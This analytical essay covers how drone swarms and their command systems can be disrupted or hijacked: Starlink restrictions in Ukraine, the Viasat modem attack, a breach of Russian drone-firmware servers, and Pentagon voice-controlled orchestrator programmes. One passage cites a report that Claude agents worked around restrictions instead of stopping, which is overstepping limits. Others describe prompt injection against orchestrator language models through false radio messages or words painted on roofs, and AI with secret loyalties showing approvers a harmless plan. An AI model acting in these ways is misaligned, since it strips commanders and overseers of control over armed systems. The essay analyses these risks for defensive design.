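Boats that could exchange data over a mesh network, or that carried a stored plan, could have continued the exercise. But anyone trying to stop them during that hour would have needed another way to reach them. Drifting may be the safer default for armed boats near a shipping lane, but in a war it would make them easy targets.

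Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere is worth the risk of an outage. That may be right for accidental outages, which are usually short, but a supplier can keep a deliberate shut-off in place for as long as it likes.

### A switch outside the chain of command

By the end of 2025, Russian forces had attached smuggled Starlink terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how SpaceX and the Ukrainian government responded. SpaceX made terminals disconnect above about 90 kilometres an hour and shut off every terminal in Ukraine whose user had not registered it with a Ukrainian military or civilian system.

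Russian forces had come to depend on thousands of smuggled Starlink terminals, TechSpot reported. The restrictions began with a speed limit, followed by a list of approved terminals, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. This probably explains why the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, dates the block to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, dates it to 5 February.

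Ukrainian officials described a disaster for the Russian army, with command paralysed and assaults suspended, and some Russian commentators also described chaos. Kolomychenko, writing about three weeks later, expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command, because Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cables. Her judgment seems more reliable for command posts than for drones. A cable behind the front cannot replace a satellite link on a drone 80 kilometres beyond it, and the Institute for the Study of War reported that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply lines.

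The list also gave Ukraine a new single point of failure to protect. Some Ukrainian units lost their connections because they had not yet registered, and at first officials updated the list only once a day. An intruder who could delete entries could have disconnected Ukrainian units too. Russian forces tried to add entries by looking for Ukrainians who would register smuggled terminals for them, much like enrolling false members in a swarm.

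Ukraine's military terminals avoided the February speed limit because they could use Starshield, SpaceX's military service, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 14 October 2026, SpaceX limited Starshield as well. Ukraine received no warning and had to cancel some missions, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). One army corps reported that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. The drones kept flying, and at those speeds a drone covers 300 to 670 metres in that time.

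Sources disagree on the exact speed limit. Serhii Beskrestnov, the expert who inspected Russia's V2U drones and by then a presidential adviser, put it at 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza reported that it fell to between 60 and 80 the next day. *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the limit rose instead, from 60 in the early hours of 14 October to 161 by that evening. It adds that terminals disconnected two or three minutes after passing the limit. That delay could explain much of the confusion, since a drone might have changed speed by then.

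It is also unclear who ordered the limit:

- Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).
- President Trump denied making the decision and said nobody should blame Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, as Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, report.
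- Musk first said that the US government decides such limits, then wrote "We simply enforced our terms", according to Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that terminals were again working while moving at more than 400 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian units had felt the effect of the order within hours but could not tell who had given it. The CCAST team had a similar problem after two commanders shared a swarm.

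In these accounts, SpaceX and the White House could block drone missions fairly selectively, but nothing suggests that they could send the drones to new targets. A speed limit cuts off a terminal on a fast drone but not one in a trench, so whoever sets it can stop one kind of mission and allow another. Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that the limits hampered drones that intercept Russian attack drones and drones that carry supplies to the front.

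President Zelensky saw the limits as retaliation for Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. But the limits affected other drones. The ones that attack refineries already used other links, because Starlink doesn't work inside Russia.

Quorum tasking would not have prevented any of this, because the supplier could cut the connection without sending the drones an order. Dividing the fleet into cells with separate keys would not have helped either if every cell used the same satellites. Ukraine would have needed a second supplier, a chain of radio relays, or drones that could finish their missions alone. Ukrainian commanders would not have been able to call back drones that were operating alone.

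### Genuine commands from an intruder

The Viasat attack of 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, is the clearest case of someone using a fleet's own management system to attack it. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder entered through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part of the network that operators used to run the service. The intruder then sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

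Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes. They included most of the previously active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network. A factory reset could repair them, but Viasat found it faster to replace many of them, which would be impossible for a drone in flight, and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. Aerospace America cites a Johns Hopkins paper reporting that a fifth of the German wind turbines operated by Enercon could no longer be controlled remotely. The intruder may not have intended this. *Reviewing the 2022 KA SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments* notes reports of serious effects on Ukrainian military communications, but Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. Both accounts can be true if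 Ukrainian units were using ordinary commercial modems.

Those government users were on a different part of the network, which acted as a separate cell. This division limited the attack, although a cell with tens of thousands of members is still very large. Checking signatures on the commands would not have helped if the captured management system signed them automatically.

Two other precautions might have limited the attack. Viasat could have required a second person, on a separate system, to approve any command to more than a few modems. It could also have limited such commands to batches. If operators had to send each command to a hundred modems at a time and wait ten minutes to see whether those modems stayed online, an intruder could have reached only 500 in 45 minutes. The modems, or a system the intruder had not captured, would have to enforce the delay. The delay would also slow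 urgent repairs, which is a minor drawback for home internet but might be a serious one for drones under attack.

Viasat believes the attack was meant to interrupt service, and the modems had no weapons or mission to misuse. An intruder in a drone fleet's management system could disable the drones or, with a tool like the one that updated RISE's robots, change how they behave.

### The servers behind Russia's converted drones

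In July 2025, attackers gained access to a system that supplied software to a very large number of Russian drones. The volunteer group Russian Hackers for the Front distributes this software, "1001", which is modified software for drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It removes limits on where and how high the drones can fly, among other changes useful in war. The group sends it from its servers to special laptops at service centres, where staff install it on the drones (Shakirov, *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*).

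The attackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the laptops and shut the servers down. The group then told the centres to disconnect their laptops. According to Shakirov, the attackers did not replace the software or seize control of large numbers of drones. They seem to have had no direct access to drones already at the front, which received the software only at a service centre.

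The group claimed to have converted 200,000 drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Outsiders can't verify these figures, and at least one expert questioned the group's earlier claims. Shakirov finds the figures plausible because they amount to 500 to 560 drones a day, or one or two per centre. If the attackers had quietly altered the software instead of announcing themselves, about 5,000 drones might have received the altered version within ten days.

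The group called the risk of hidden changes "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. It later checked the software installed during the week before the attack and reported no changes. That check would miss changes made in an earlier break-in, and the group had an obvious reason to reassure soldiers. Still, it admitted the attack and told hundreds of centres to stop using its laptops, which makes its account more believable.

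Shakirov thinks the group kept distribution under tight control so that civilians and Ukrainians couldn't get the software. This made its servers a single point of failure. Several independent servers would have let the centres keep working when one went down. If the developers also signed each version on an offline computer, the laptops could reject altered software even from a captured server.

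### One stealth drone in Iran

In December 2011, Iranian television showed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that had come down about 140 miles inside Iran. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's radio links, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent it false satellite navigation signals. The drone supposedly landed in Iran because its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan.

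American officials rejected this. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that US officials and engineers thought a navigation problem had probably caused a crash. The head of the US Air Force later said that Iran had nothing to do with it and that the Air Force knew the cause, but would not release the details, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*. Western experts told the Monitor that the engineer's story was plausible, but American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by measuring its own motion, which false satellite signals can't alter. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Iran brought the drone down.

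Even if the engineer's account is right, the method worked without breaking into the control link, so Iran did not gain access to the American control system. Iran got one aircraft from a fleet of fewer than ten, and the United States kept flying the others.

Iran captured only one aircraft partly because only one was there. False navigation signals can reach every receiver in range, so a hundred drones flying together might all have landed in the wrong place, whether they took orders from a station, a leader or each other.

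The engineer's story also shows that setting a drone's landing site before launch isn't enough to protect the drone. An intruder who can mislead it about its position can make it land elsewhere without changing the stored coordinates. The drone would need to check its position against another source, such as camera images of the ground.

### No reported takeover of a military swarm

No report of these incidents describes an intruder giving a military swarm a new mission. The closest case is the RQ-170, but that was a single aircraft, and the United States denies that it was hijacked. Researchers have steered swarms off course in simulations and small laboratory tests, but that is much easier than taking over a fleet at war.

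The lack of a reported takeover is only weak evidence that none has happened. There have been few chances for one, since the swarms reported in combat have been small. A successful takeover might also stay secret. If three had taken place and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 51 percent chance that the public had heard of none.

Millions of people notice a Starlink outage, but only the two armies involved might know that a swarm had been hijacked, and both might prefer to say nothing. To anyone else, drones that suddenly turned away would appear to have malfunctioned.

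Secrecy and self-interest also affect what is known about the reported cases. The Navy's outage became public eight months later, and only because Reuters obtained internal documents. The Record called the admission about the 1001 software rare for a Russian developer of military technology. Later that month, hackers said they had attacked the Russian drone maker Gaskar and that thousands of drones would reach the front late. Gaskar said it was working normally, and The Record could not verify the hackers' claims.

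The Viasat case has the strongest evidence, because the company published a detailed account of its own failure and customers in several countries lost service. It shows that one management network can disable tens of thousands of devices, but not how often this is likely to happen to drones.

These cases also don't show how the three ways of controlling a swarm rank in reliability. Nearly all of them involve a central supplier or server, but systems that depend on one are also the most widely used, so they would produce most of the known failures even if they were no more fragile than the alternatives. A fair comparison would require the number of missions each kind of swarm has flown without trouble, which armed forces don't publish.

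## What military programmes are asking for

The Pentagon publishes little about how it protects its swarms, but its contests and contract announcements show that it wants to buy drones that steer themselves, communicate over networks without a hub, and need very few people to give them orders.

### A $100 million contest

The clearest example is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one person direct a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, opened a contest to build it, with up to $100 million in prizes (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The unit runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. Replicator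 missed a key delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

The software has to task vehicles "at the fleet level" and work with those of any maker. Commanders should be able to state what they want in plain language, by voice, text or touch, instead of clicking through menus. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. One puts five craft into a formation, and the other has vehicles hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. In theory, any member of the armed forces could give such orders without special training.

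This is close to what RISE tested at Fort Campbell, where one operator gave orders and central software assigned the tasks. The contest extends the idea to vehicles from many makers and to users who haven't spent years with the system. Plain-language commands would also help an intruder, who could redirect the fleet without first learning how it works.

The guidance also says the orchestrator must work over intermittent radio links, and may eventually have to run in the field without access to a distant data centre. It must give operators a realistic picture of which links are working, "preventing false assumptions of control". That would have helped the CCAST commander who complained of flying blind. But if units carry their own copies of the orchestrator, each copy will need protection against intruders, as a spare command node would.

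Companies had until 25 January to apply, and the contest was due to last about six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The public record therefore doesn't show how many vehicles anyone has directed with the software or how well it interpreted their commands.

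### From a spoken order to vehicle commands

The competitors can design their orchestrators differently, but the published requirements and one company's product suggest roughly how such a system works. Strachan, in *Team Players*, quotes one of the Defense Innovation Unit's examples: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The software might handle this order as follows:

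1. Speech-recognition software turns the words into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a standard command that contains an action (follow), a target (the vessel), a distance (20 kilometres) and a restriction (stay out of radar coverage).
3. Planning software chooses the vehicles and picks actions for each from a "playbook" for that type of vehicle.
4. The software checks the plan against limits that the operator has set, such as areas the vehicles may not enter.
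5. Each vehicle receives its own order and works out how to steer.
6. The vehicles report back, and the software logs what happened and changes the plan if necessary.

AI Spectrum India, a minor outlet, lists a standard command format, playbooks and logs among the requirements. NextGen Defense also lists limits set by the operator.

A language model is the obvious tool for translating the order, and a company could also use one to plan the mission, check the plan or change it later. Scout AI's Fury seems to use language models extensively. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, it gives each vehicle its task in natural language, so the vehicles presumably need language models too. When one aircraft finds the target, Fury redirects the others while a person supervises.

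A model that only translates needs to read little more than the operator's words, but one that changes the plan must also read the vehicles' reports, which the enemy can influence. Strachan warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. An enemy might try this by sending a false radio message or painting words on a roof where a drone's camera would see them.

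Even a model that only translates the operator's orders handles every one of them. If it turns "the next valley" into the wrong coordinates, all hundred drones will fly to the wrong place, and the order will carry a valid signature if the console signs it after translation. A sensible safeguard is to show the operator the translated order on a map and have the console sign it only after the operator confirms it. This takes a few seconds, and it works only if the software that draws the map is separate from the model.

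Strachan also points out that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and argues that any authority given to the orchestrator should be explicit, limited and reversible. Written limits may not be enough. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Those agents were not controlling drones, but their behaviour is a good reason to have the vehicles enforce the limits themselves. According to Uncrewed Systems, Fury's orchestrator enforces the fleet's limits, including who has authority to do what, so a fault in the orchestrator could affect both the plan and the check on it.

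Voice control also makes it harder to know who is giving the order. In an imagined battle Strachan describes, an officer authorises a strike by saying a name and a number aloud. Anyone who overheard a code like that could repeat it unless it changed each time. The console would need to identify the speaker another way, such as with a physical key.

### What OpenAI, SpaceX and xAI would supply

The Pentagon selected two bids that list OpenAI as a partner, including one led by Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that its technology would translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

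An OpenAI spokesperson said the bids include the company's open-source technology (Manson, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). A contractor can run an openly released model on its own computers, so OpenAI probably couldn't shut it off remotely the way SpaceX shut off Russia's Starlink terminals. But OpenAI would also struggle to stop a contractor from giving the model a bigger role than the bid describes.

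People familiar with the contest told Manson that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI plan to work on the whole project together. The contest's five phases start with software and move on to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". Neither company commented, and nobody has published how much of this work a language model would do.

If SpaceX won, one company could supply both the software that tasks the drones and the satellite links that carry their orders. In October, a speed setting on those links was enough to make Ukraine cancel missions. A supplier that also ran the tasking software might be able to send drones to new targets, unless the armed forces denied it access to the signing keys.

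Other AI companies set different limits on their involvement. Anthropic bid unsuccessfully to have Claude translate a commander's intent and also coordinate the fleet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. Claude would not have chosen targets, and a person could have monitored and stopped the system. Google withdrew on 11 February after the Pentagon had selected its proposal. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

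Some defence officials agreed with the narrower role, telling Manson that generative AI should translate orders but not control how the drones behave. That boundary is useful if someone enforces it in the software. All these reports rely at least partly on anonymous sources or unpublished documents, and the roles could have changed since the spring.

### Distributed networks and central tasking

The Pentagon had already bought separate pieces of this system under Replicator. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, the Defense Innovation Unit chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI in November 2024 for a networking project called ORIENT. It also chose Swarm Aero, Anduril and L3Harris for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), a project on coordinating vehicles.

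ORIENT asked for networks that would let operators direct and redirect many types of drone in real time, including drones beyond the horizon. Defense Daily reports that the unit also wanted mesh networking, resistance to jamming, strong encryption and intrusion detection. The ACT winners were to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles. According to ExecutiveGov, the solicitation asked for screens from which people could manage hundreds of vehicles, and for software that combines all sensor detections into a single track for each target.

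The Pentagon was buying both a distributed radio network and a central place to give orders. The network protects the fleet against the loss of a radio hub, but it also extends the reach of whoever has the authority to assign the fleet's tasks.

Encryption and intrusion detection protect much less against someone at an authorised console than against outsiders. Viasat, whose modems were attacked in 2022, probably understands this better than most suppliers.

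The Pentagon is also testing leader-follower control. On 8 January 2026, in the first experiment of a project called Swarm Forge, one "brain" drone led three attack drones against three simulated tanks. Breaking Defense describes two accounts of who picked the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, while Auterion, which supplied the software, said a human operator had designated them. Perhaps the operator chose the tanks and the leader then found them again with its camera. If the narrator was right, anyone who could mislead the leader might have redirected all three attackers.

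In its official call for the next stage, the Pentagon's digital and AI office asks for autonomous systems "under meaningful human command" (CDAO, 2026). In a four-drone test, that phrase could mean that a person approves each target or only starts the mission.

### One program on many consoles

The companies that won the ACT contracts sell software for fleets of any size. Anduril says that in an Army test, its Lattice software let one soldier manage a team of aircraft that found and destroyed a missile site (Washington Technology, *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, 2024).

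L3Harris' *AMORPHOUS* (2024), a sales document, goes further and advertises a single user commanding hundreds or even thousands of vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and in space. The company's Jon Rambeau compared the software to "an orchestra conductor", according to Janes (2025). Controlling thousands of vehicles was still a goal when L3Harris presented the software to reporters in February 2025. It had controlled only a few systems by then, according to Davis (2025) in *L3Harris Unveils AMORPHOUS C2 Software*.

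L3Harris calls the command arrangement "distributed". The vehicles make some decisions themselves, such as closing a gap when one of them is lost. Several users can watch the fleet and hand control to one another, which is useful if a command post comes under attack. But passing control between users doesn't divide it among them, and each person who can receive control is another possible target for an intruder. The document doesn't describe what proof the software requires before a handover.

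The armed services are also looking for common controllers, which are consoles that can each operate several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* describes efforts by the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command in October 2026. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) promotes common software, common control and common routing networks across its ground robots and drones.

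With common controllers, soldiers have fewer systems to learn, and a unit can replace a lost drone with one from another maker. These controllers don't have to concentrate tasking authority, because a thousand soldiers can each have the same kind of console with permission to command only their own ten drones.

An intruder could get into many of those consoles at once through a shared flaw or a captured update server. Buyers could reduce this risk by standardising the message format while using programs from different suppliers to write and check the messages. Defense Daily reports that the Defense Innovation Unit ruled out proprietary interfaces for ORIENT, which should make this easier.

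### A single headquarters

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and hopes to have it working by 1 October 2027.

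The published plans for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command are mostly about buying, building and training. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about working with industry to build and sustain affordable drones. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. None of this requires a central console that could redirect drones already in flight.

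The headquarters could still have a lot of influence over who can control the drones. If it chose the common software, approved the updates or kept the register of signing keys, someone who captured the headquarters might gain access to far more drones than any single operator controls. The people preparing the command also have ties to the orchestrator contest. Project Agincourt's chief executive, Owen West, is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, spoke for the orchestrator programme in November.

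The three kinds of concentration give an intruder different powers and call for different safeguards.

| What the fleet shares | Example | What an intruder might gain | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | The orchestrator | Every vehicle assigned to that operator, at once | A quorum, or several operators with separate keys |
| One software layer | Common controllers | Every console with the same flaw or the same bad update | Programs from independent suppliers |
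| One headquarters | Autonomous Warfare Command, if it manages keys and software | The power to choose who can give orders and what their consoles run | Keys and approvals held outside the headquarters |

A country could have one of these without the others. Ukraine's Spider's Web attack was run from a single headquarters but reportedly used a separate pilot for each drone. The American programmes could eventually combine all three, with a single command choosing the software that lets each operator direct a fleet.

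### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Defense One points out, this means the machines must be subject to human judgment, which is looser than requiring a person to control each one.

The directive's original 2012 version also required designers to minimise failures that could let unauthorized parties take control. The 2023 version still requires protection against this, including cybersecurity and safeguards against tampering, and the protection must be stronger where the possible consequences are worse. By that standard, a console for a thousand armed drones should have much stronger protection than a console for ten.

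The Pentagon's directive requires several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts, and again before the armed forces field them. But it doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command, or require a second person to approve a new mission.

The published requirements for the orchestrator, ORIENT and ACT include logs, operator-set limits, encryption and intrusion detection. They don't mention quorum tasking or separate keys for parts of a fleet, though classified guidance or individual contracts may contain more. Good logs would help investigators afterwards, but they can't stop drones from carrying out a false order.

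### Dividing control or keeping one commander

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues for dividing control of military AI. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A leader who can replace them with AI systems no longer needs their cooperation. With an orchestrator, only one person might be able to block an unlawful order to attack a parliament, and that person may be the one giving it.

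They also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, built to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. A second human approver would offer only partial protection, because the orchestrator could show both people a harmless plan and send the drones a different one. The drones would need to check signatures made on separate devices that display the actual order.

Military officers have serious reasons to resist dividing control. It conflicts with unity of command, the long-standing principle that one commander should be responsible for each objective. Two commanders can send the same vehicles in different directions, and even the cooperative pair at Fort Campbell had trouble telling whose orders had caused what. A single commander can also stop an attack quickly when civilians appear. If five officers have to approve a strike, each may assume that the others checked it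 carefully, and after a mistake it may be hard to tell who was responsible.

These arguments are stronger against giving several people an equal say in running a mission than against requiring a second person to confirm a commander's order. No officer in an American nuclear missile launch centre can fire a missile alone, and the need for a second officer doesn't make it unclear who ordered the launch. A swarm could have one responsible commander who needs confirmation to order an attack on a new area, but not to order the drones home.

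How much the delay matters depends on the mission. Drones flying at 60 kilometres an hour take five minutes to reach a valley five kilometres away. Waiting 30 seconds for a second approval would add 10 percent to that time, which seems an acceptable delay in return for protection against a captured console. Drones defending a ship against a missile may not have 30 seconds. Limits fixed before launch would work better there, such as permission to attack only objects approaching the ship.

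The harder disagreement is about who the approvers should be. A second officer in the same unit can catch an intruder or a rogue operator, but gives little protection against a leader who can replace both officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument therefore supports choosing approvers whom no single leader can dismiss. Many commanders would see this as giving outsiders a veto over military operations, and in a fast-moving war they might be right to refuse it. A compromise would require outside approval only for rare orders, such as deploying armed swarms inside the country.

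Congress could write such a rule into the law that creates the Autonomous Warfare Command. Project Agincourt planned to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. But West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers as needed. Parts of the new structure could therefore begin work before Congress sets any conditions.
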